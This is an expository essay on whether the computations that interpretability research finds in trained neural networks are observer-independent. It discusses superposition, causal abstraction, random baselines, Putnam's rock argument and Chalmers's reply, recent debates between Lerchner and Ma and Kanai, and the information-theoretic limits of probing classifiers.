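# Observer-independent accounts of computation in trained neural networks

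## What does it mean to find a computation inside a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. People design the procedure that adjusts them, but nobody writes down the steps the finished network should follow. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out afterwards how it works. Its findings are often claims that a network performs some computation, such as keeping track of whether a quotation is still open. Such a claim is *observer-relative* if it holds only under a labelling that somebody has chosen, and *observer-independent* if it holds under every relabelling that leaves the system's responses to interventions unchanged. It is often hard to tell which kind a result is, partly because of the way networks store information.

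### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A network works in layers, one after another. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, write it as a chain of functions. The input $x$ goes into the first function, which gives a list of numbers $h_1$. Each later function takes the previous list and gives the next, and the last one turns the final list into probabilities over the possible answers $y$:

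$$h_1 = f_0(x), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = f_\ell(h_\ell), \qquad p(y \mid x) = f_L(h_L)$$

Each number in a list is the *activation* of one unit, or neuron. If a layer has 1,000 units, its activations on any one input are a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, called the layer's *activation space*. Claims about what a layer represents are claims about how the points for different inputs are arranged in this space.

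A language model learns by predicting text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts all the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This procedure doesn't specify any internal variables, such as ones that track grammar or arithmetic. If the model develops such variables, it is because they helped with prediction.

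Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer has a particular layout. At each position in the text it carries a running vector, the *residual stream*, which each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's work as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

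The attention block (Attn) mainly moves information between positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's initial encoding plus everything the blocks have added so far.

### Patterns spread over many units

Most units in a neural network do not seem to stand for just one thing. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, cites an attempt to explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model, using short descriptions written by GPT-4, a later model. The descriptions captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 neurons, or under 2%.

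The usual alternative is a *distributed representation*, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit helps encode many items. Suppose a layer with two units must encode whether a sentence is a question and whether it is in the past tense. If the two activations are plotted as a point, "question" moves the point one step diagonally up and to the right, and "past tense" moves it one step diagonally up and to the left.

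| Question? | Past tense? | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| no | yes | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| yes | yes | 0 | 1.41 |

Neither unit stands for either fact. Unit 1 is 0 both for past-tense questions and for sentences that are neither questions nor in the past tense. Unit 2 is 0.71 whenever exactly one of the facts holds, whichever one it is. Rotating the axes by 45° leaves the layer unchanged but gives each fact its own coordinate. The coordinate (unit 1 + unit 2)/√2 is 1 for questions and 0 otherwise, and (unit 2 − unit 1)/√2 is 1 for the past tense and 0 otherwise.

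The choice of axes can reverse a conclusion about what a network computes. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a tiny network that takes two truth values, coded as 0 and 1, and correctly outputs "true" only when both are true. It rotates the pair of inputs by 20° into two hidden units, adds the units together, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. To test whether the first hidden unit represents the first input, we can run the network on (false, true) but overwrite that unit with its value on (true, true), which is about 0.60. If the unit represented the first input, the network should now output "true". Instead, the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so it outputs "false". But if we rotate the hidden pair back by 20° and make the same swap on the first rotated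 coordinate, the network outputs "true". Geiger and colleagues call the negative conclusion from the first test spurious because the choice of axes was arbitrary.

An analyst can't pick the right axes by looking at how much information they preserve, because every rotation preserves all of it. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives the two-dimensional case. When a rotation spreads a signal from one coordinate over two, a predictor that uses both loses nothing, though a predictor that uses only one may do worse. *Network Dissection* (2017) applied random rotations to a layer of 256 units in AlexNet, an image classifier, and each rotated layer had exactly the same discriminative power as the original.

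Individual axes matter in some parts of a network. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately (the common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero), so rotating the vector of unit values before this step would change the result. Barez and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis. They say the residual stream has none because no operation singles out its individual axes, so a property may lie along any direction.

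A layer with 10,000 units has room for only 10,000 perpendicular axes, so if it stores a million properties, no rotation can give each one its own axis, and the properties must share. Researchers call this *superposition*. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against confusing it with the easier case in the table above, where a rotation is enough.

### Decoding, intervening, decomposing

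An analyst can try to decode a variable from a network's activations by training a separate model, called a *probe*, to predict the variable from them. For example, the analyst could collect the activations for many sentences, label which sentences are questions, and train the probe to predict the labels. If the probe predicts accurately on new sentences, the activations contain information about whether a sentence is a question, in a form the probe can decode. This does not show whether the network uses that information.

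*Interventions* test this directly. The analyst sets some internal quantity to a value, often one taken from a run on a different input, as with the 0.60 above, then lets the rest of the network run and looks at the output. If the network's answers change just as a simpler algorithm's would, the analyst has some reason to say that the network runs that algorithm. The theory of causal abstraction makes this comparison exact.

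The remaining option is to decompose the activations without first naming a variable. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. People then look at the inputs that activate a direction and try to say what it stands for. A *feature* is a direction or region that they take to stand for one property of the input.

Much of this work relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces of activation space, such as lines and planes. In the two-unit example, each fact corresponds to a line. If the hypothesis holds for a property with direction $\phi$, then the projection $\phi^\top h$ approximately measures how strongly the property is present in the activations $h$, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should shift the network's behaviour accordingly.

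Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version says that linear features best represent all concepts, and the weak version says this is true of some. The weak version has decent support. Linear probes succeed on many models and many concepts, and researchers can steer a model's behaviour by adding a single direction to its activations. The strong version has known counterexamples, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces. Sutter and colleagues add that networks compute nonlinear functions, so there is no reason in principle to expect them to store everything linearly. An analyst who looks only for linear features is therefore making an assumption about the network that will be false in some cases.

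### One gate, two functions

The problem of labelling predates these methods and arises even with a single electronic component. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate with two inputs and one output. Every voltage is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading high as 1 | Reading high as 0 |
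|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate computes AND if high voltage is read as 1, and OR if it is read as 0. The voltages are the same under both readings, and nothing in the gate favours one over the other. The engineer Ralph Slutz had a similar example in about 1950. Not every gate's function depends on the reading, since a NOT gate computes NOT under both.

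Voltages have to be sorted into groups before they can be labeled, and Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir show in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that the grouping is a separate choice. Their example is a device with three voltage bands. It outputs 7–10 volts if exactly one input is at 7–10 volts, 0–3 volts if both inputs are at 0–3 volts, and 4–6 volts otherwise. The device computes OR if we count both upper bands as 1, and exclusive OR (true when exactly one input is true) if we count only the top band as 1. There is the same freedom with continuous quantities. A machine that adds its inputs multiplies if we read each quantity $x$ as standing for $2^x$, and slide rules rely on this.

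*Pondering computation in the real world*, an essay on how physics relates to computation, extends the worry to neural networks. Suppose that AlexNet, retrained to recognise cats, outputs 0.98 for a photograph of a cat. Does anything inside the network make that number mean "cat", or does the meaning come from the person reading it? A reader of the essay replied that the labels are arbitrary conventions, and that circuits which differ only in their labels do the same calculation. That seems reasonable, but if AND and OR differ only in their labels, we can say only that a gate computes one or the other, which is less than an engineer usually wants to say. Some philosophers have extended this freedom of labelling so far that every physical system computes everything.

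### The choices in a network

How people use and train a language model settles part of the labelling. Its inputs are tokens and its outputs are probabilities for tokens, and an analyst can't swap these labels for others. Geiger and colleagues make the same point about their own small network, where use and training determine how to read the inputs and outputs, but experiments have to establish how to read anything in between. The gate's ambiguity is therefore mostly a problem for the middle of the network, where the analyst has several things to decide.

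Researchers have to choose which variable to look for. A probe that detects questions won't reveal a property nobody thought of, and people can fail to recognise a property even when they have found the direction that tracks it. A comment under *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. A researcher who knows little thermodynamics sees it rise when the system warms up and again when two separate gases mix, and wrongly concludes that it lumps together unrelated things.

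The analyst also chooses the coordinates and the class of permitted recodings. This class may include only mild recodings, such as rotations, or also functions that bend and stretch activation space, provided they are invertible, meaning that another function can undo them. A wider class lets the analyst find more structure, and there is no obvious place to stop widening it. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an analyst who permits every invertible recoding can match any network to any algorithm. Permitting only linear recodings avoids this problem, but that restriction comes from the linear representation hypothesis, so the analyst's findings then depend on that hypothesis.

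The choice of inputs also matters. If we test the gate only on cases where both inputs agree, its output always equals its inputs, so AND, OR and a plain wire fit the data equally well. With neural networks, the missing cases are rarely so obvious. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the field, treats the object of study as a network together with a distribution of inputs, and notes that explanations often fail when that distribution changes.

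Interventions raise a similar difficulty, since the analyst chooses which quantities to overwrite and what values to give them. Large networks contain redundant pathways. If either of two pathways is enough to produce a behaviour, removing one at a time doesn't change the behaviour, and an analyst who only tests them separately may conclude that neither matters.

### Untrained networks as a test

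With so many choices, an analyst could find structure that came from the method. The standard check is a *random baseline*, in which the analyst runs the same analysis on an untrained network or dictionary. If the same structure appears there, the original result does not show that training produced the structure in the trained network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis indicated that parts of the salmon's brain responded to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number. The paper reports a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model. It randomises all of BERT's parameters, runs the model on 300 sentences from film reviews, and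 searches the activations for signs of whether each review is positive. Several correlations are nominally significant, and a simple probe predicts the sentiment with accuracy that the paper calls nontrivial.

A random network still maps different words to different activations, so a probe can learn to tell "wonderful" from "dreadful" using information that was already in the input. In this example, correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. In harder cases, a result is large compared with chance but no larger than the same method gives on a random network, and only a comparison with that baseline will reveal the problem.

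Intervention experiments have the same problem. Sutter and colleagues took language models with random parameters and an algorithm for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They searched for nonlinear recodings under which the models would match the algorithm. They scored each match by its *interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts, and reached 100%. Since these models had learned nothing, much of the perfect score must come from the search for the recoding.

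A match with the baseline means that this method, with these settings, gives no evidence that training produced the structure, though the trained network may still have it. Even when the result beats the baseline, training may have made a variable easier to decode without the network ever using it. Analysts can also use milder baselines to ask narrower questions. They can randomise only one block, shuffle the labels that a probe learns from, or use a copy of the network from partway through training.

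The result of comparing a trained network with an untrained one also depends on choices made in the analysis. Several studies that compared artificial networks with recordings from the visual cortex have found that untrained networks match the recordings as well as trained ones, or better. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) re-examines one such result, in which an untrained network matched scans of the primary visual cortex better than a trained one when the images were 224 pixels wide, but not when they were 32. The paper traces the untrained network's advantage to a convention for normalising the data. In a second dataset, with scans of eight people, no analysis that used that dataset's standard normalisation put the untrained network ahead.

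## Can a computation be a fact about a system rather than a reading of it?

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one makes sense only if a trained network can really perform a computation. Some philosophers deny that any physical system does. On their view, a computation belongs to a description that somebody has to supply. If they are right, better baselines won't help, because there is no fact about what the network computes.

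### Putnam's rock

The most extreme version comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who helped establish the idea that minds are computational and later rejected it. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state. Putnam begins with automata that take no inputs, so the next state depends only on the present one.

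In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) reconstructs Putnam's argument before attacking it. He reads Putnam as assuming, roughly, that a system implements an automaton during some period if there is a mapping $f$ from physical states to the automaton's states such that, whenever physical state $p$ causes physical state $q$, the automaton's rule takes $f(p)$ to $f(q)$.

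On Putnam's account, we can map the states of a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 to those of an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. He holds that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because changing radiation and gravity from its surroundings always reach it. If we divide the seven minutes into one-minute intervals and let $s_1$ be the set of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, $s_2$ the set for the second, and so on, no two sets overlap. We then define two broader states, $a$ as "$s_1$ or $s_3$ or $s_5$ or $s_7$" and $b$ as "$s_2$ or $s_4$ or $s_6$", and map $a$ to A and $b$ to B.

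| Minute starting | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical state | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ | $s_5$ | $s_6$ | $s_7$ |
| Broader state | $a$ | $b$ | $a$ | $b$ | $a$ | $b$ | $a$ |
| Automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The rock has now gone through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any automaton of this kind. We list the sequence of states the automaton would pass through, divide the time into one interval for each step in the sequence, and group the intervals that share a state.

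Chalmers does not dismiss "$s_1$ or $s_3$ or $s_5$ or $s_7$" as an unnatural state of a rock, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could justify doing so. Neural networks give another reason for caution. A direction spread over a thousand units also looks like an arbitrary grouping to someone who examines the units one by one, but it may still be the right thing to study.

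John Searle reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990), he claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same form as the program. He also made a second point that he considered deeper. We define a computer by an assignment of 0s and 1s, so people say that trained pigeons could be one, but nobody says this about a carburettor, which we define by the physical effect it produces. Searle concluded that syntax (the pattern of symbols and the rules for changing them) exists only relative to someone who treats physical states as symbols, and is not a physical feature like mass.

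Searle thought that requiring causal relations among program states could probably rule out the conclusion that a wall runs WordStar. But he thought computation would still depend on an observer, because someone would have to assign the symbols. Answering Putnam's argument therefore doesn't necessarily answer Searle's.

### Transitions that never happen

Chalmers replies to Putnam that the rock matches only one run of the automaton. A system implements a rule such as "A goes to B" only if it *would* go into the state for B if it were in the state for A, however it got there. The rock fails this test in two ways.

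If the rock's surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a physical state that belongs to neither group. Putnam argued that a perfect calculator could deduce the rock's next state, but the deduction also uses information about what the surroundings will do during the next interval. Chalmers rejects the use of this information because the rock's present state must determine its next state.

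The rock also has nothing that corresponds to the states a run never visits. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, where C goes to D and D goes to C. A run that starts in A never reaches them, so Putnam's construction assigns them no physical states. His construction matches only a *trace* of the automaton, the list of states from a single run, and many different automata share that trace.

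Chalmers then shows that his own objection is too easy to meet. He considers a system with a clock, a part that steps reliably through a sequence whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays in whatever position somebody sets. A diver's watch has both, at least until its hands return to an earlier position. With the dial at 1, we map the odd ticks of the clock to A and the even ticks to B. With the dial at 2, we map the odd ticks to C and the even ticks to D. Then if the watch were in a state mapped to C, it would go into a state mapped to D. By adding dial positions, we can cover any automaton without inputs, so Chalmers concludes that every system with a clock and a dial implements all such automata.

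His remedy is to require more structure. He uses automata whose overall state is a list of separate components, each of which we must map to its own part of the physical system. The rules state how each component's next value depends on the input and on the other components. An automaton with 20 two-valued components has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, overall states. We can match each of these states to a different tick of a watch, but the watch doesn't have 20 parts such that changing the fifth alters exactly those parts the rules say it should. Very few systems meet this requirement, and those that do have a causal organisation that resembles the automaton's. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) builds on a similar idea, that a computational model explains a system by identifying causal structure in it.

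Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, still rely on a weaker form of Putnam's result, in which any physical system implements a given computation over a finite interval under a suitable mapping. That may be true of a trace, the sequence of states in a single run, but a trace is closer to a recording than to a computation. An analyst who claims that a network compares two numbers means that it would also compare other pairs of numbers.

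A more serious objection is that one system may pass Chalmers's test for several complex automata at once, as Shagrir argues in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*. This is awkward for Chalmers because he wants implementing the right automaton to be enough for having a mind, and such a system might then have several minds. The AND/OR gate shows that the problem also arises for the narrower question of what a system computes. Each row of its table describes what the gate would reliably do, and this remains true when we swap 0 and 1. The gate therefore supports all the required conditionals both as an AND gate and as an OR gate. Chalmers's test excludes the rock and the wall, but it doesn't settle which of the two functions the gate computes.

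Dividing a system into components also raises a problem specific to distributed representations. In the small network that Geiger and colleagues built, two hidden units carry two truth values, rotated by 20°, so that neither unit holds either value. The network implements an algorithm that keeps the two truth values apart if a weighted sum of units can be a component, but not if a component has to be a single unit. Chalmers's definition gives a clear answer only after we have decided what counts as a component.

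### Sorting states by what the mechanism does

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini tries to derive this decision from the system itself. As Ma and Kanai (2026) summarise his account in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, a computing system is a mechanism whose organised parts manipulate states according to a rule. The rule depends only on differences between the states, not on what they are made of or what anyone takes them to mean. The names "0" and "1" are arbitrary on this account, but the mechanism determines which voltages count as the same digit. In the gate with two voltage bands, inputs of 0.3 and 0.5 volts count as the same digit because they have the same effect, while an input of 1.2 volts has a different effect and so counts as a different digit.

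This improves on a free choice of mapping because it gives the gate a definite function, although that function has no name yet. Two digits make four possible pairs of inputs, and exactly one of those pairs produces the less common output.

The account is harder to apply to the three-band device that Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe, which computes OR or exclusive OR depending on whether we count the middle band as 1. The device responds differently to all three bands, so a follower of Piccinini can say that it has three digits and that its true function is a table with nine rows. Both two-valued readings are then exact summaries of that table. But suppose we wire the device into a larger circuit whose other parts respond identically to 5 volts and 8 volts. In that circuit it works as an OR gate, and the extra distinction has no effect. The number of digits therefore depends on where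 we draw the boundary of the mechanism.

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the account still needs an observer, though it doesn't make this explicit. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) distinguishes two things that he says people confuse. *Discretisation* is the physical process by which a system settles into stable states, as when a transistor holds at 5 volts. He accepts that this happens without us. *Alphabetisation* is the assignment of those states to a finite set of symbols, which he says only a "mapmaker" can do. He describes the mapmaker as an active agent with experiences, so he thinks computation presupposes consciousness and could not produce it.

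Lerchner's example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key used to interpret it, the series is a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of share prices. If we divide the voltages into states at a different granularity, it is noise. Nothing in the voltages favours one key over another. He extends the point to neural networks. The activations in a digital network are floating-point numbers, which are symbols from a finite set that engineers defined in a standard. Lerchner says the point also applies to analogue hardware, because once someone identifies a charge pattern as a "hidden state", a mapmaker has already alphabetised it.

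The melody example is weaker than it looks. Like Putnam's rock, it concerns one sequence of states with no inputs and no alternatives, so Chalmers's requirement that a system have reliable transitions between states it never enters applies here too. Most of the readings also differ only in what the states stand for, but the noise reading changes which states we distinguish.

Lerchner argues from the way a computational description groups physical states. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event in a circuit, yet the description leaves it out, and he concludes that the causal story of the computation follows the mapmaker's rules and not the physics. But if both voltages leave the next gate in the same stable state, the difference has no lasting effect on that gate either, even with nobody watching. He needs a further argument that sorting states by their effects is the same kind of act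 as naming them.

### Labels, partitions and grain

Ma and Kanai deny that a computation can be a fact about a system rather than a reading of it. They write about consciousness, but readers can judge their account of implementation separately. It is the most detailed recent attempt to say which parts of a computational description an observer supplies. They divide the observer's contribution into three kinds of choice, which they call tiers.

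| Choice | Example in a language model | Can an experiment count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Writing the two ends of a direction as 0 and 1, or as 1 and 0 | No, since the model behaves identically under both |
| Partition | Treating one layer as the system, in rotated coordinates, and overwriting one coordinate at a time | Yes, if the predicted effects do not appear |
| Grain | Treating activations of 0.60 and 0.61 as the same state or as different ones | Ma and Kanai say that the system's dynamics fix the answer, given a partition and a criterion |

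The division in the table is Ma and Kanai's, though the examples are illustrations. "Partition" covers the boundary of the system, the variables into which we divide it, and the set of interventions we allow. Ma and Kanai accept everything Lerchner says about labels, and they agree that theory guides the choice of partition, as it does in every science. But because a partition can be wrong, they reject the claim that it is just another label.

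In the 20° network, the partition into single hidden units led to a prediction that failed, while the partition into rotated coordinates passed the same test. Writing "true" as 1 predicts nothing, so no experiment could count against it. Lerchner might answer that choosing the allowed interventions also means choosing a kind of alphabet. Ma and Kanai reply that this treats both choices as equally arbitrary, when only the choice of interventions leads to predictions that can fail.

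To settle the grain, or level of detail, defenders of observer-independent accounts point to criteria that use only the way a system responds to interventions. One criterion selects the level with the most effective information, a measure of how much can be learned about the system's next state by intervening on its present one. Another, from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, selects the level at which the system's causal structure is at its maximum. Observers who use the same partition and criterion should in principle agree on the grain.

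A computational property must therefore meet two requirements to belong to the system. The first, C1, is that the property must survive every relabelling that preserves the system's transitions and its responses to interventions. A triangle's angles similarly stay the same when we swap the x- and y-axes. "This gate computes AND" fails C1 because it becomes false when we swap 0 and 1. "Exactly one of the four input pairs gives the less common output" passes because it stays true after the swap.

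The second requirement, C2, is that the property must rest on several variables that constrain one another, and the system's response to interventions on those variables must reflect this organisation. A bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms, passes C1 and responds reliably to interventions, but it fails the first part of C2 because, in a simple description, it has only one variable. A recording of a system's activity fails the second part because interfering with the playback doesn't produce the response the original mechanism would have given.

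### An attractor network and a lookup table

Ma and Kanai apply the requirements to a Hopfield network, a set of connected units that settles into one of several stored patterns, or attractors. For example, in a network with four units, each unit is either plus or minus, and the units take turns adopting the majority value of the other three. All plus and all minus are both stable. If we start from all plus and flip one unit, it returns to plus. If we flip three, the fourth also becomes minus, and the network settles at all minus.

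Renaming the units changes none of this, so the two stable patterns and the sets of starting points that lead to each satisfy C1. The network also satisfies C2, because each unit depends on the others and a small disturbance has a different outcome from a large one.

If the units update in a fixed order, a table with 16 rows, one for each starting pattern, can reproduce every final result of the network. For a starting pattern with three units at plus and one at minus, both systems give all plus. If we overwrite two of the plus units with minus before the network settles, it has three units at minus and ends at all minus. The table has no units to overwrite partway through. We can change the answer stored in a row, but that changes nothing else. Ma and Kanai describe the table's response to this kind of intervention as undefined or degenerate, and conclude that the table shares the network's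 outputs but not its mechanism.

The contrast is convincing, and it matters for interpretability because it means that behavioural tests alone can't establish which computation a system performs. But it depends on first choosing which internal states to disturb, and Ma and Kanai say that they draw it under a fixed partition and a fixed set of interventions.

They conclude that a transformer that starts afresh with each session does not meet C2 from one session to the next. A standard chatbot's activations are transient, and what persists from one moment to the next is mostly in the text of the conversation, in external memory or in the weights. Such a model therefore lacks a set of variables that sustain one another across sessions, however complex each forward pass (one run from input to output) may be. This may count against consciousness in the model, but it does little to settle whether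 a forward pass performs a particular computation.

C2 seems too strict for that purpose. Within a single forward pass, earlier layers affect later ones but not the reverse, so the variables do not constrain one another mutually. Requiring mutual constraint would also rule out the 20° network, which plainly computes something. Only C2's demand for characteristic responses to intervention carries over to trained networks.

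### Chosen boundaries

Bishop and Nasuto side with Lerchner against both Piccinini's account and Kanai's. They criticise an earlier statement of Kanai's view, made in an unpublished manuscript and a post on X, with the slogan "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." They agree that causal organisation is independent of observers, and that voltages constrain other voltages however anyone describes them. But they object that describing this organisation as a computation still requires someone to choose the system's boundary, its states, and what counts as input and output. They argue that physical facts alone do not settle these choices, and that evolution does not settle them for a brain either, because natural selection favours mechanisms that do something useful, which does not give them a computational description.

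One strand of Bishop and Nasuto's argument would also make weight depend on an observer. They say that "the right causal organisation" picks out a type, that types are abstract, and that a mapmaker must decide which systems belong to the type. But "weighs one kilogram" also picks out a type, and although people chose the kilogram as a unit, they don't decide which stones weigh one kilogram.

Bishop and Nasuto's main example is the AND/OR gate, which Ma and Kanai can accept without weakening their account because it concerns labels. Bishop and Nasuto also note that fewer computational functions remain consistent with a logical system as it grows more complex. A language model is more complex than a single gate, and its inputs and outputs already have settled readings, so there is much less room to relabel it.

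The point about boundaries and states is harder to dismiss, and Ma and Kanai largely concede it. They say that the grain is independent of observers only if we have already fixed a partition and a set of interventions in an empirically disciplined way, and they do not claim that anything inside a system selects the partition. Both sides therefore agree that somebody chooses the partition, but they disagree about whether this makes the computation a mere reading of the system.

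Ma and Kanai argue that a bad partition makes false predictions. This answers the charge that any partition will do, but it doesn't show that only one predicts correctly. In the three-band device, the grouping that gives OR and the grouping that gives exclusive OR both correctly predict the output for every pair of inputs we could set, so no experiment of this kind will eliminate either.

Still, the two readings are compatible, just as the heart can both pump blood and secrete hormones. The device computes OR under this grouping whether or not anyone has thought of the grouping. An observer chooses which grouping to consider, but the device determines which function is computed under it. This seems a good reply to Bishop and Nasuto, who infer from the role of choice that computation is only ever a description.

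Putnam can give the same reply. Under a suitable grouping, a diver's watch goes through the states of any program without inputs, and that is also true whether or not anyone has thought of it. To exclude such cases, we have to limit the groupings, and we need some basis for the limit. The proof by Sutter and colleagues shows that neural networks raise the same problem. If we allow every invertible recoding of the activations, no partition we reach by such a recoding could be wrong, and we would lose the difference between partitions and labels that Ma and Kanai's defence depends on. Their defence works only if the analyst restricts the recodings enough that some of them can fail.

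The choice of grain is also less secure than it first seems. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that different criteria can select different grains in the same system, and that the choice of criterion depends on one's theory of what consciousness is. Someone who wants to know how a language model does addition has no such theory to guide the choice, and would need another reason to prefer one criterion.

An analyst can accept all of this and still make claims about what a network computes. Each claim has to state its partition, which consists of the layer, the coordinates, the permitted recodings and the interventions. The claim is worth little unless the same procedure could have failed when given a different algorithm or a network that had learned nothing.

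## What does a successful probe show?

Probing is easy to run because it requires only activations and labels. The test is also easy to pass, since a probe of unlimited power will find almost any variable in almost any network, including one that has learned nothing.

### Training and testing a probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, looked for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in an early language model called ELMo. They ran ELMo on 39,832 sentences from a corpus that marks every word with one of 45 tags, which gave them an activation vector $h$ and a tag $y$ for each word. They then trained probes to predict $y$ from $h$, leaving ELMo's own parameters alone. Some probes were linear, and others had a hidden layer:

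$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b), \qquad p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$$

Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ in the linear probe, or $W_1$ and $W_2$ in the probe with a hidden layer. The function $g$ is ReLU, and softmax turns the 45 scores into probabilities. On sentences outside the training set, the linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and the probe with a hidden layer tagged 97.3%. When the variable is a set of quantities rather than a category, such as the probabilities in a belief state, the probe is a regression.

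Most English words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe can do well just by recognising the word, even if ELMo has not learned parts of speech. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained a probe on ELMo's bottom layer, which represents each word without its context, and the probe still tagged 93.7% of words correctly. A probe can therefore get most of the way to 97% without any information from the rest of the sentence.

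*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of probing, notes that researchers have taken high accuracy as evidence that a representation is good, that its information is readable, or that a classifier can extract it. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between these claims. It depends on the activations, but also on the labels, the type of probe and the amount of training data.

### Every layer has all the information

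Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that we already know whether a layer contains information about a part of speech, before we train any probe. Let $S$ be the sentence, $T$ the tag and $R$ the layer's activations. They measure information by *mutual information*, the average number of bits by which seeing $R$ reduces our uncertainty about $T$:

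$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is our uncertainty before we see the activations, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains afterwards. We can't compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe gives an upper limit. If $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's expected loss in bits, then

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

The gap shrinks as the probe's predictions approach the true probabilities, so the best-performing probe, however complex, gives the best estimate. This contradicts the common advice to use simple probes because a complex one might learn the task by itself. Pimentel and colleagues reply that, in terms of information, learning the task is the same as finding the structure.

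Now suppose that the layer never gives two different sentences the same activations. If $f$ is the part of the network up to this layer, so that $R = f(S)$, then some function $f^{-1}$ recovers the sentence from the activations. Processing a variable can never add information, so

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;R) \ge I(T; f^{-1}(R)) = I(T;S)$$

Since the two ends are equal, everything between them is equal too, so the layer contains exactly as much information about the tag as the raw sentence does. The same argument works for any other variable. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well English sentences determine parts of speech, and we would learn nothing about the network from it.

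Pimentel and colleagues defended their assumption by noting that activations can take infinitely many values, so two inputs are extremely unlikely to share the same ones. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved that transformer language models satisfy the assumption when their parameters are random, and that training preserves it. They found no such overlaps in billions of tests on six models, and their algorithm reconstructs the exact input text from the activations. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to the model's output probabilities. It also points out that the proof is about real numbers, whereas activations in practice have finite precision.

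Invertible recodings of the activations leave mutual information unchanged, so it has the invariance required of an observer-independent property. But this invariance is so broad that mutual information can't distinguish one layer from another, or a trained network from an untrained one. A probe can distinguish them only if there is a limit on what it can extract, and the analyst chooses that limit.

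Real probes have limits anyway, because they learn from finite data. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's activations with a simpler *control function* $c(R)$, which keeps only the identity of the word and represents it with a fixed vector. They call the difference the gain:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

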